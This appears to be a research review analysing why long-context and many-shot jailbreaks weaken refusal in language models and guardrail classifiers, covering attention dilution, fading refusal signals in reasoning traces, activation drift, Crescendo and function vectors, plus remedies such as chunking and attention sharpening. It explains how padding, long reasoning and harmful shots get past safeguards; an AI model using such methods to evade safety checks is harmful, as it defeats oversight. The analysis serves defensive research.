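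If every word drew equal attention, the share would have fallen 128-fold, so the guardrails resisted dilution considerably. In a single head with fixed attention scores, a fourfold fall would mean that the passage and the template text together carry as much weight as more than 10,000 words of filler. But the average combines very different heads. In each guardrail, 5% of the heads accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention on the passage.

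The next measurement was the logit margin, which is the logit for an "unsafe" verdict minus the logit for a "safe" one. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before the softmax, so a positive margin means the guardrail scores "unsafe" higher. With benign text, the average margin fell in all six guardrails as the context grew, and in several of them the margins for many harmful texts ended up below zero. With repeated passages, the average margin did not fall systematically.

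Attention, margin and recall were also correlated across the 48 combinations of guardrail and length. After controlling for the logarithm of length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The researchers call this consistent with a causal chain but do not claim that it proves one. They also controlled only for length, not for the guardrail, so much of the remaining variation may lie between guardrails. If it does, the correlations partly show that guardrails that attend more to harmful passages detect them better.

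Interventions give better evidence of cause. In contexts of 8,192 to 32,768 words, the six guardrails flagged 47.8% of harmful texts. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage and the template, this rose to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead, it fell to 24.0%, so the shorter input does not explain the improvement. But hiding the filler removes all its effects, including anything it contributes to a "safe" verdict.

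In a narrower intervention, the researchers changed only the last token's attention to the harmful passage, in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured that passage over the filler. Doubling this attention raised recall by 1.5 points, quadrupling it by 3.8, and multiplying it by eight by 6.4. The same changes in randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

This is the most direct evidence that lost attention causes some of the missed detections, but the gains are small for such a strong intervention. In a head with 10% of its attention on the passage, multiplying that weight by eight and rescaling all the weights to add up to 1 raises the share to 47%. But recall rose less than a third as much as it did when the filler was hidden. The rest of the loss may arise in other heads, at earlier tokens, or through something other than attention.

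### Splitting the text and sharpening attention

*LongGuard* also reports two remedies that need no retraining. Chunked detection splits the text into segments of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if any segment looks unsafe. Attention-head sharpening divides the selective heads' attention scores by a number below 1, which widens the gaps between scores. For example, dividing by 0.5 turns a gap of 2.5 into 5, which raises a 20-token request's share of attention among 10,000 other tokens from 2% to 23%. Sharpening doesn't require locating the harmful passage, because it only widens the lead in attention scores that the passage already has in those heads.

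The researchers chose the settings based on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or a response. They scored the results with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful). Average F1 across the six guardrails rose from 64.9 to 82.0 with chunking and to 76.4 with sharpening. False alarms also rose, from 16.9% of harmless texts to 29.4% with chunking and 21.9% with sharpening.

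Chunking raises the false-alarm rate because each segment can trigger a false alarm. A 32,768-word text split into 64-word segments needs 512 separate classifications, and the guardrails wrongly flagged 75% of harmless texts of that length. If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% per segment would produce this result.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a related problem with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Probes that averaged over tokens with softmax weights raised too many false alarms in long contexts. The paper instead takes the highest-scoring token, so that averaging does not hide harmful content in a small part of the text. Long contexts can apparently cause false alarms as well as misses in softmax-based probes.

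Sharpening is more useful than chunking as evidence about the cause because it leaves the text unchanged and alters only how the selected heads distribute their attention. Chunking reduces length, dilution and unfamiliar positions all at once, and it also gives the guardrail short texts like those it was trained on.

None of this shows that refusal in a chat model fails in the same way. A guardrail only has to judge a whole document, but a chat model also has to find and answer one request, which requires it to keep attending to that request. Hadeliya and colleagues also found that padding can increase refusals, as it did in GPT-4.1-nano. They suspect that differences in safety training may explain why padding affects models so differently.

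### Refusal over long reasoning traces

Zhao, Fu and colleagues studied reasoning models in a similar way. In a pilot study, they gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. It complied with 27% when they replaced its reasoning with a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. They found no such trend when they later tested their jailbreak on GPT-5-mini, where it succeeded on 72%, 76% and 68% of requests at minimal, low and high reasoning effort. However, with 50 requests these differences could be chance, and the effort setting does not directly determine how long the model reasons.

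The researchers gave Qwen3-14B a puzzle followed by a request, and it produced a 47,000-token trace of puzzle reasoning. They cut tokens out of the middle to make versions of about 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens, which varied the length but kept the prompt and the end of the trace the same. They ran the model on each version and recorded the refusal component at the last token.

For harmful requests, the component fell as the trace grew, most in the late layers. The same happened when a persona prompt surrounded the request. For harmless requests, the component barely changed, so longer traces did not push every activation in one direction. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar but weaker pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

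These results establish that the signal is weaker at the end of the puzzle reasoning, where the researchers measured it. The model has not yet turned to the harmful request at that point, so a low refusal component might mean only that it is still processing the puzzle. The researchers also compared successful and failed attacks, but they measured these at the last token of the complete answer, which is too late to show that a weak signal caused the outcome. They report the raw projection without the size of the whole activation, so the results do not show whether normalisation weakened the signal further.

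A refusal component can also collapse without any added text. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested a method that replaces a prompt with a short series of learned vectors. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, harmful prompts normally produced a strong projection onto the refusal direction, but in most layers their compressed versions looked like prompts the models would answer. Compression shortened the input, so a weak refusal component is not by itself evidence of dilution.

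A single direction may also capture less of what drives refusal in reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models and found that ablating refusal directions increased harmful compliance less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and also damaged general ability. In models trained on another model's reasoning traces, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. Ablation had a large effect in Qwen3-14B, so the direction is a reasonable measure for that model, but it might be a poor one for others.

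### A ratio that cannot detect dilution

To link the weaker signal to attention, Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured attention from the last response token to the harmful request and the puzzle in the prompt. For each attention head, they divided the request's share by the puzzle's. As the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the average ratio fell from 0.190 to 0.158, a drop of about 17%. They interpret this as attention dilution.

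The arithmetic does not support that interpretation. If token t has the attention score s(t), its weight is e^s(t) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^s over the whole context. Then

ratio = (Σ over H of e^s(t) / Z) / (Σ over P of e^s(t) / Z) = Σ over H of e^s(t) / Σ over P of e^s(t)

Extra reasoning tokens increase Z, but Z cancels in the ratio between attention to the request and attention to the puzzle. If the scores stay the same, a longer trace lowers both by the same factor, so the share of attention on the request could fall from 50% to 0.5% without changing the ratio.

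Because the cancellation is exact within a single head, a falling ratio there means that the scores themselves changed. The researchers report falling ratios in individual heads, including two in layer 30. They also report an average, which could mislead if they pooled attention across heads before dividing, because heads lose attention at different rates.

The scores might change for at least two reasons. After thousands of tokens of puzzle reasoning, attention may favour the puzzle text because the model is using it to continue the reasoning. The request also comes after the puzzle, so it is closer to the start of the reasoning. If a head favours nearby text, the request's relative advantage shrinks as both spans become more distant. In either case, attention shifts from the request towards the puzzle, which differs from dilution by the sheer quantity of text.

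Ordinary dilution may well happen at the same time. In the researchers' attention maps for ten examples, the first tokens of the harmful answer attend mostly to the reasoning, as expected when the reasoning makes up most of the context. A clearer test would report the request's share of all attention at every length, over the same range used for the refusal component. The researchers measured that component in traces more than ten times as long as those they used for attention.

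In their last experiment, they switched off the attention heads in layers 15 to 35 whose ratios fell most consistently as length increased. The number of heads is 60 in the main text but 6 in the figure captions. Switching off these heads weakened the refusal component more than switching off the same number of random heads, and the selected heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers.

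This is good evidence that the selected heads help to carry the refusal signal, but it does not show that a long trace weakens refusal through them. The heads may also have stood out because they attend strongly to the request, which random heads need not do. To show that length acts through them, the researchers would have to restore the heads' attention in a long trace and see whether the model refuses again. They also measured the effect only on the refusal component and did not report how often the model refused.

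### A sudden drop at the end of reasoning

The refusal signal can drop suddenly instead of fading gradually. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it at every token of a reasoning trace. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning.

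At those tokens, a small set of attention heads wrote information that made refusal less likely. Disabling a few of these heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. The information needed to refuse was evidently still available in those models but suppressed. If dilution alone explained the attacks, less of that information would be left to recover.

The two findings may be compatible because the reasoning traces were about different things. Yin and colleagues gave the models harmful requests to reason about, so the reasoning could keep referring to the harm. The traces Zhao, Fu and colleagues studied were about a puzzle, and the component had fallen before the reasoning ended. Length may also contribute to the sudden drop, since cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and led to more refusals.

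The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so the high plateau could also mean that it had learned to recognise harmful subjects. If so, the models continued to represent the request as harmful until the end of the reasoning, but they were not necessarily about to refuse.

### Attention slipping

Attention also moves away from the harmful request in much shorter jailbreaks. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured the attention the last input token gives to a request inside a jailbreak prompt, and divided it by the attention the same request receives on its own. They calculated this ratio for every head and layer in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

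Unlike the ratio for reasoning traces, this rate does measure dilution. Almost any added text will lower it, so a low rate is hard to interpret unless the length stays fixed. One attack optimised a suffix of exactly 60 tokens. The median rate in Gemma 2 9B was about 0.8 at the start of the optimisation and 0.3 at the end. Adding a suffix of that length therefore reduced attention to the request by about a fifth, and changing the suffix's content reduced it far more.

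The researchers also studied prompts with harmful examples. They had no sequence of steps from a failed prompt to a successful one, so they worked backwards, replacing between 12.5% and 100% of the surrounding tokens with the letter "x". This kept the prompt roughly the same length. The more of the original text they left, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

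This comes closest to measuring dilution in a many-shot jailbreak, but the prompts held only eight examples because longer ones exceeded the available memory. In Anthropic's tests, eight shots produced harmful answers to at most about 1% of malicious requests. Replacing text with "x" also removes the pattern the model could learn from, so in-context learning would produce the same rise in success. Eight safe examples of equal length would be a better comparison, because they would compete for attention without showing harmful compliance.

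Hu, Chen and Ho then tried sharpening attention throughout the model, testing it on successful prompts from four kinds of jailbreak, including the one with eight examples. Sharpening lowered the average success rate from 100% to 51% and slightly reduced the quality of ordinary answers. The starting rate was 100% only because they had selected prompts that worked, and some of these might have failed on a second attempt even without sharpening.

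The researchers give two reasons why sharpening could help. It might concentrate attention on the request and so restore refusal, or on the text around the request, so that the attack fails because the model misses what the user is asking for. The average success rate doesn't show which explanation is right, and the published results don't give separate figures for the prompts with examples.

### What could be diluted in a many-shot prompt?

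The repeated-passage test in *LongGuard* resembles a many-shot jailbreak in that nearly all the text is harmful at every length. Only benign text can dilute harmful evidence. Dilution can therefore explain why a jailbreak works when it surrounds a request with essays or a long puzzle, but it doesn't easily explain one that uses a hundred other harmful questions instead.

For example, suppose a head gives 3% of its attention to the target request and the rest to the text before it. If that text is benign filler, 3% of the refusal signal remains. If it consists of harmful shots that each add 80% as much signal per unit of attention as the request does, about 81% remains.

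Shots might contribute much less than that. A model may treat a harmful question as settled once it has been answered, or the compliant answers may make refusal less likely. In either case, the content of the shots would weaken the signal, and the loss of attention would explain at most part of the effect.

Guardrails still fail on many-shot prompts. When the researchers gave the six guardrails 320 such prompts, average recall fell from 93.3% in the shortest group (4,000 words) to 39.4% in the longest (64,000 words). The harmful share of the text stayed high, so the dilution that explains the Wikipedia results can't explain this drop.

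More than half of the misses came from one guardrail, YuFeng-XGuard 8B, which flagged only 10.6% of the prompts. It gave no readable verdict in 88.1% of cases, which the researchers attribute to the examples in the prompt hijacking its output. It seems to have continued the dialogue instead of judging it, which looks much more like in-context learning than a diluted safety signal. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard flagged almost all of the prompts, and the other three guardrails flagged between 75% and 81%. Chunking raised recall to 100% for all six, presumably because almost any segment of such a prompt is harmful by itself.

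A many-shot prompt could still dilute something other than harmful evidence, most obviously the target request, whose share of attention should fall as shots accumulate. To explain the jailbreak, this loss would have to affect the heads that feed refusal more than those that carry the request's content, as with padding. Unlike padding, the shots could also trigger refusal themselves, so their contribution to it would have to be small.

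The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, is another safety signal that could be diluted. Its length is fixed, so each added shot reduces its share of the context. If a model's refusals depend partly on safety instructions in the system prompt, a long series of shots could weaken those refusals. Kim and colleagues may have seen the same effect on hostile instructions, which stopped working after a moderate number of shots. Dilution of the system prompt could not explain attacks on a model that refuses just as firmly without one.

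Refusal may also depend on parts of the template that carry no meaning. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies attention heads that focus, during harmful requests, on the empty space between the markers that open and close a model's reasoning. Removing these heads lowered refusal rates much more than removing random heads. More shots could draw attention away from such tokens without changing the harmful share of the text. In most of the guardrails, however, the template and other fixed text lost only a little attention as the context grew, so attention to these tokens may be hard to dilute.

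None of these studies measures any of the three candidates as the number of shots grows from a handful to several hundred. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still describes the specific mechanism of the attack as "unexplained". The measurement is feasible in open models. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so researchers could split its contribution to the refusal direction into the parts that come from the system prompt, the shots, the target request and the template. If the target request is being diluted, its contribution should shrink while the shots add little. A growing negative contribution from the shots would instead mean that they are pushing the model away from refusal.

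## Do harmful examples push the model's internal state in a consistent direction?

Nobody has split up the refusal signal in this way, but one experiment tracks how the model's internal state for a harmful request changes as shots accumulate. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Kejia Chen and colleagues report an "activation drift", in which the state for a fixed request moves step by step from the region of harmful prompts towards that of benign ones. They argue that the shots act like fine-tuning on harmful data. The drift is plausible, but the experiment does not link it to harmful content, and the theoretical argument is largely circular.

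### Movement towards the benign side

The researchers started with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, with no shots. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and kept the top two directions. They report that the main axes of the plane these define reflect the difference between harmful and benign prompts. They then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful shots before a fixed harmful request and projected the activation at the last token onto the plane.

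In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the activations for one-shot prompts clustered among those for harmful prompts. With 16 shots they lay entirely on the benign side, and the clusters for 2, 4 and 8 shots fell in order between the two. This order is unlikely to be chance, since it appeared in both models. The researchers conclude that each shot adds a small, consistent shift.

That conclusion depends on the distances between clusters as well as their order. If each shot moved the activation by the same amount, the gap between neighbouring clusters would double each time, and more than half of the movement from 1 shot to 16 would come after the eighth. If the clusters were evenly spaced, each new shot would add less than the one before. The researchers call the drift near-linear, but a straight path across the plane is compatible with either pattern.

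The average activation can also move smoothly while individual activations jump between two states. If the share in the second state rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, the average moves steadily towards that state. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, found some evidence of two states in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images as well as text. They collected activations from the model's responses after different sets of examples and fitted statistical models with one to four clusters. Two clusters fitted best after a penalty for complexity, which is consistent with their Bayesian account of competing safe and harmful modes. But refusals and compliant answers are different texts, so activations from responses could form two groups even if the state before the answer had changed gradually.

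Most attacks failed at shot counts where the drift to the benign side looks complete. In Kejia Chen and colleagues' main results, the attack on Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded on 39.5% of HarmBench requests with 32 shots, twice as many as in the longest drift prompt. In their separate test of longer prompts, it succeeded on 22.0% with the same number of shots. Ma and colleagues' 16-shot prompts succeeded on only 16% of AdvBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B. The fixed request may have been unusually easy to jailbreak, or an activation's position in this plane may be only loosely related to refusal.

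The experiment also has no control with safe shots or with filler of the same length, so the drift could come from harmful compliance, from any run of answered questions, or from a longer prompt. It could also come from repetitive formatting, because the questions in the harmful examples all opened with the same phrase and the answers were all bulleted lists. The prompts that define the plane had no conversation before them, so the plot would look the same if earlier text of any kind shifted activations towards the benign side.

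### What a fixed plane can miss

A plane reduces the thousands of numbers in an activation to two, so activations that are close together in the plane may be far apart in the full space. Kejia Chen and colleagues do not report which layer they used, how many activations they plotted or how much of the variation their plane captures, which can be very little. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar plane to Llama 3 8B's activations on harmful and benign responses, and it captured 6.7% of the variance.

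A direction can also change its meaning as a conversation develops. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. With no earlier conversation in the prompt, it worked well on new questions. When they told the model to give the opposite of every true answer and showed it two examples, the direction reversed, and false answers scored as more "factual" than true ones. A direction they fitted for ethics also reversed.

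The researchers then included such reversed prompts when fitting the direction, to make it less dependent on how the model was expected to answer. The direction still reversed during two role-play conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model claimed to be a god. This happened only for questions related to the conversation, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they had been. Replaying a script the model had not written had much the same effect. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

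These results make activation drift more believable, since they show that examples and dialogue can substantially reorganise a model's activations, but they also make the drift harder to interpret. A many-shot prompt might move a request to the benign side of the plane because the model no longer represents it as harmful, or because that side no longer means "benign" after 16 harmful dialogues. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could refit the plane with harmful and harmless requests that both follow the same shots. If the two kinds still separate cleanly, the model has kept the distinction.

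### Fine-tuning without changing the weights

Kejia Chen and colleagues explain the drift by treating the context as a temporary change to the model's weights, then using a gradient calculation to work out how that change would move the request's activation.

The first step relies on Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. Let A(x) be the output of an attention layer for a token x by itself, and A(C, x) its output for the same token after a context C. Let W be the first weight matrix of the multilayer perceptron that follows. In a simplified transformer block,

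W A(C, x) = (W + ΔW) A(x)

ΔW = W [A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The left side of the first equation is what the model calculates with the context present. The right side gives the same result with no context but with altered weights. The change ΔW has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row of numbers.

Suppose, using single numbers instead of matrices, that the weight W is 2 and the context raises the attention output from 3 to 4.5. The result is 2 × 4.5 = 9. A weight of 3 applied to the original output of 3 also gives 9, so the context has the same effect as raising the weight from 2 to 3, although the model never actually changes the weight.

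The equation holds for any context and any weights, including those of an untrained model. "Lorem ipsum" filler therefore has its own ΔW, just as harmful shots do. Attention dilution also produces one, because paying less attention to the request changes A(C, x). It is mathematically correct to describe a context as a low-rank weight update, but this cannot show that the model has learned anything from the examples.

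Dherin and colleagues also write the sequence of updates as gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce a loss. They acknowledge that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way if a suitable loss is chosen for each step. In the example, moving the weight from 2 to 3 is one step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, on a loss equal to −W. This loss is derived from the update itself and need not be related to the probability of a harmful answer.

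In some cases the resemblance to training is closer. For a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights, Dherin and colleagues proved that the update matches one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. In transformers they trained on linear regression, the implicit updates and fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. But regression on number pairs is very different from a dialogue about fraud. A follow-up, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), extends the equation but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

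Two of Dherin and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the claim that a many-shot prompt is equivalent to harmful fine-tuning. The exact weight update depends on the token being processed, but fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all inputs. The change from each additional piece of context shrank towards zero as the context grew, whereas a constant displacement per shot would have kept it the same size.

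### A formula that does not grow with the number of shots

In the second step, Kejia Chen and colleagues consider how the activation Z of the request would move if the weights took a small gradient step on N harmful examples:

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) (J g₁ + … + J g_N)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, J describes how the activation responds to small changes in the weights, and η is the step size. The formula is a first-order expansion, so it omits terms that become negligible when the step is small enough. The researchers say the formula proves that processing N examples moves the activation in the direction that fine-tuning on them would.

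The proof is circular. It defines the new activation as the result of a gradient step, then calculates what a gradient step does. It never shows that reading examples in a prompt amounts to such a step on the probability of their answers. *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) avoids this problem because it uses the same formula to define a steering method. The method estimates the effect of a gradient step on a few examples and adds it to the model's activations. It steered behaviour in up to 95% of cases, so shifts of this kind can be effective, but this does not mean that a model produces them unaided when it reads a prompt.

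Even if we accept the gradient step, the formula does not explain why more shots make the attack stronger. It divides by N, so it depends on the average gradient. If the shots are similar, extra examples only reduce the noise in that average, as in Anthropic's toy model of averaging over shots. The clusters should then tighten around a fixed centre instead of moving across the plane.

Replacing the average with a sum would make the shift grow with the number of examples, and the researchers do use a sum in their formula for explicit fine-tuning. Suppose one example moves the request a tenth of the way to the benign side. Sixteen such examples would still move it a tenth of the way under the average, but 1.6 times the full distance under the sum. However, the approximation is reliable only for small steps. With 16 examples, the main term is 16 times as large but the leading neglected term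 is 256 times as large, so the formula would be least reliable for long prompts, where the attack works best.

Researchers could test the idea without this algebra by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the same N examples that they place in the prompt, then comparing how the two treatments move the activation of the request. Highly similar displacements would support the account, provided that the similarity was clearly higher than for fine-tuning on harmless examples in the same format. Kejia Chen and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They use the theory to design a defence that adds a single example of refusal to the prompt, but the defence could work even if the theory is wrong.

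### Drift over several turns of conversation

A model's internal state can move towards the benign side without harmful examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied Crescendo, a jailbreak that starts with innocuous questions and builds on the model's answers until the model produces something it would refuse if asked directly. They tested Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's activations when it begins to produce harmful content. In automated tests, Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original model and 54.2% on the hardened one. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the success of single-prompt attacks to an average of 3.8%.

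The researchers then examined five successful conversations. They kept the final harmful response fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns were included in the context, so any change in the response's activations had to come from the context. To measure the change in all dimensions, they trained classifiers on activations from ordinary harmful and benign exchanges. These classifiers were more than 99% accurate on similar exchanges not used in training.

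As the researchers restored more of the conversation, the classifiers generally labelled fewer of the response's tokens as harmful. The number usually fell most when the first turn was restored, so the change was less gradual than in the many-shot experiment. When they replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose sharply.

They also presented the whole history as one user message and got nearly identical results. The model therefore did not need to treat the earlier answers as its own, a fact that many-shot jailbreaks also depend on. Hiding the model's earlier answers made the final response look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's questions probably had more influence.

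A Crescendo history is mostly benign on its surface, so it is not very surprising that it makes the response look benign. It is more surprising that a series of openly harmful dialogues moves a request in the same direction. One explanation is that the "benign" side partly reflects something the two contexts share, such as an assistant that keeps answering. But Bullwinkel and colleagues measured tokens in the response, while Kejia Chen and colleagues measured the end of the prompt, so the two directions may have little in common. Bullwinkel and colleagues also caution that their classifiers may detect some other difference between Crescendo and ordinary exchanges, and they did not compare the conversations with unrelated text of equal length.

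The evidence that content matters is better for a different kind of drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how closely a model keeps to its default assistant persona by projecting its activations onto a single direction. Across 15,000 user messages for each model, technical questions and well-defined tasks kept the projection high, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature lowered it. Length alone would not produce this pattern, but the study covers natural changes of subject, not the effect of adding more examples of one behaviour.

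### A push or a fading signal?

Activations could drift because harmful examples push them in some direction or because the refusal signal fades. Either would move a harmful request towards the benign side, but the two would affect a harmless request differently.

Suppose that a typical harmful request has a refusal component of 10, measured relative to the average harmless request, which is therefore at 0. Fading multiplies each component by a number below 1. A push adds the same amount to both:

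| | Harmful request | Harmless request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shots | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Signal fades by half | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Push of −5 | 5 | −5 | 10 |

Dilution and a push from the harmful examples would both move the model's internal state on a harmful request towards its state on harmless ones. Dilution can only shrink the safety signal to 0, whereas a push can move the state past the average for harmless requests. A push can also have a large component perpendicular to the refusal direction, for example towards the persona of an assistant who answers everything.

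In the reasoning traces that Zhao, Fu and colleagues studied, the component shrank for harmful requests and barely changed for harmless ones, which is the pattern of a fading signal. The published drift experiment followed only a harmful request, and its plane was built around the difference between harmful and benign prompts. The ordered movement could therefore come from a push, a fading signal, or both.

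Other jailbreaks can have an effect closer to a push. In Chua and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, the semantic rewrite made the harmfulness component negative while the refusal component was active. If harmless prompts lie near zero, a negative value is more than a weakened signal. Both signals recovered strongly once the model was writing its answer to the rewritten request or the persona prompt, but that was too late to stop the answer.

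*TrajGuard* (2026) describes a similar sequence in three models. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the activations often overlapped with those of benign prompts, then moved towards the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. If many-shot jailbreaks behave the same way, the state at the last input token is temporary, and the model may still represent harmful content as harmful while writing it.

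The best evidence for a common direction comes from older models and mostly from attacks other than many-shot jailbreaks. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) subtracted each model's average activation on plain harmful requests from its average on jailbroken versions of the same requests. The vectors for different jailbreaks pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 (identical directions would score 1).

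The researchers then subtracted these vectors from the activations during attacks that had succeeded. On average, the success rate fell from 100% to below 14% for every vector in all four models. One vector, taken from a few-shot jailbreak, lowered the rate to between 0% and 7%. A random vector of the same size left the rate at 57% to 71%, so disruption alone explains only part of the effect.

Ball and colleagues suspected that the shared direction might represent a loss of perceived harmfulness. Effective jailbreaks lowered the measure of perceived harmfulness in most of the models, but the size of the drop was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak worked. The shared direction may therefore also include something other than a weaker safety signal.

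The same method would work for many-shot prompts. Researchers could put harmful shots, safe shots or filler of the same length before both harmful and harmless requests, then measure how far each context shifts the model's representations of the requests, both along the refusal direction and outside it. If harmful content causes the drift, harmful shots should shift the representations further than safe shots or filler do. Researchers could then subtract the extra shift during an attack to test whether it causes compliance. If the model refuses again only when they remove the part outside the refusal direction, the shots are doing more than weakening a safety signal.

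## Do harmful examples form a function vector?

For many simple tasks, a language model condenses the examples in its prompt into a single vector. Adding that vector to the model's activations makes the model do the same task when the prompt has no examples. If harmful examples produced such a vector, it would be strong evidence that the model learns compliance from them. No published study appears to have extracted a vector from harmful examples and tested it this way. The nearest evidence comes from how models behave when given harmful examples and from vectors that researchers obtained by other means.

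### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied tasks such as giving a word's antonym, a country's capital or a French translation. They first ran a crude test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged its activation at the last token over many prompts containing examples of antonyms, then added the average to its activation on a prompt that gave a new word without examples. GPT-J gave the antonym 24.3% of the time, so the average must have carried some information about the task.

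To isolate that information, they looked for the attention heads responsible:

1. They ran the model on prompts with examples of a task and recorded each head's average output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task.
3. In the shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
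4. They repeated this for every head, averaged the effects over all tasks, and kept the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J they kept 10 heads out of 448, and in Llama 2 70B they kept 100 out of 5,120.
5. For each task, they added up the average outputs of these heads. The sum is the function vector.

They then added the vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks:

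| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when it saw ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector carries. The average of activations reached 9.5% accuracy in GPT-J without examples, which suggests that selecting the heads matters.

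The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences, where GPT-J gave the antonym 46% to 68% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the vector. The vector does more than favour certain words, because when Todd and colleagues built a new vector that favoured the same top 100 words, its accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. Function vectors also lost most of their effect in late layers, so they probably start a computation that the remaining layers carry out.

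### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the whole residual stream instead of selected heads. Each example in their prompts was a pair of words joined by an arrow, and the prompt ended with a dummy word and an arrow. They took the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer as the task vector. Because they used a dummy word, the vector could not contain the answer for the word they wanted to test. They then ran the model on the test word and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the arrow's activation with the task vector.

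Across 18 tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models achieved with examples. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. Hendel and colleagues also inserted the vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In the two other task pairs they tested, the model followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers therefore seem to rely mainly on the summary at the last token rather than on the examples themselves.

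*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets a useful standard by requiring a task vector to perform nearly as well as the examples and better than a prompt without them. To meet it, a compliance vector would have to raise the attack success rate in a short prompt to nearly the many-shot level.

### What later work changed

Anthropic's derivations of the power law start from induction heads, which researchers had widely regarded as the main mechanism of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The strongest heads of the two kinds hardly overlapped. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector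 heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy substantially.

The result depends on the measure. Yin and Steinhardt also calculated how much better a model predicts the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. In all but the smaller models, induction heads mattered more for this measure, though the difference shrank with model size. The result may also depend on the measure in many-shot jailbreaks, where induction heads could lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a long harmful answer by copying phrases and layout from the shots, while compliance depended on other heads.

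In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) broke task vectors into features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In Gemma 1 2B, they found task-execution features, with about 90% of their total activation at the arrows before answers. Adding one of these features to a prompt without examples usually improved performance on a single task. They also found task-detection features, which were active earlier in the prompt, where an example had completed the task. Disabling the detection features also disabled the execution features. A many-shot jailbreak could use a similar pair, with one feature detecting that an assistant has answered a harmful question and another producing compliance when the next answer begins.

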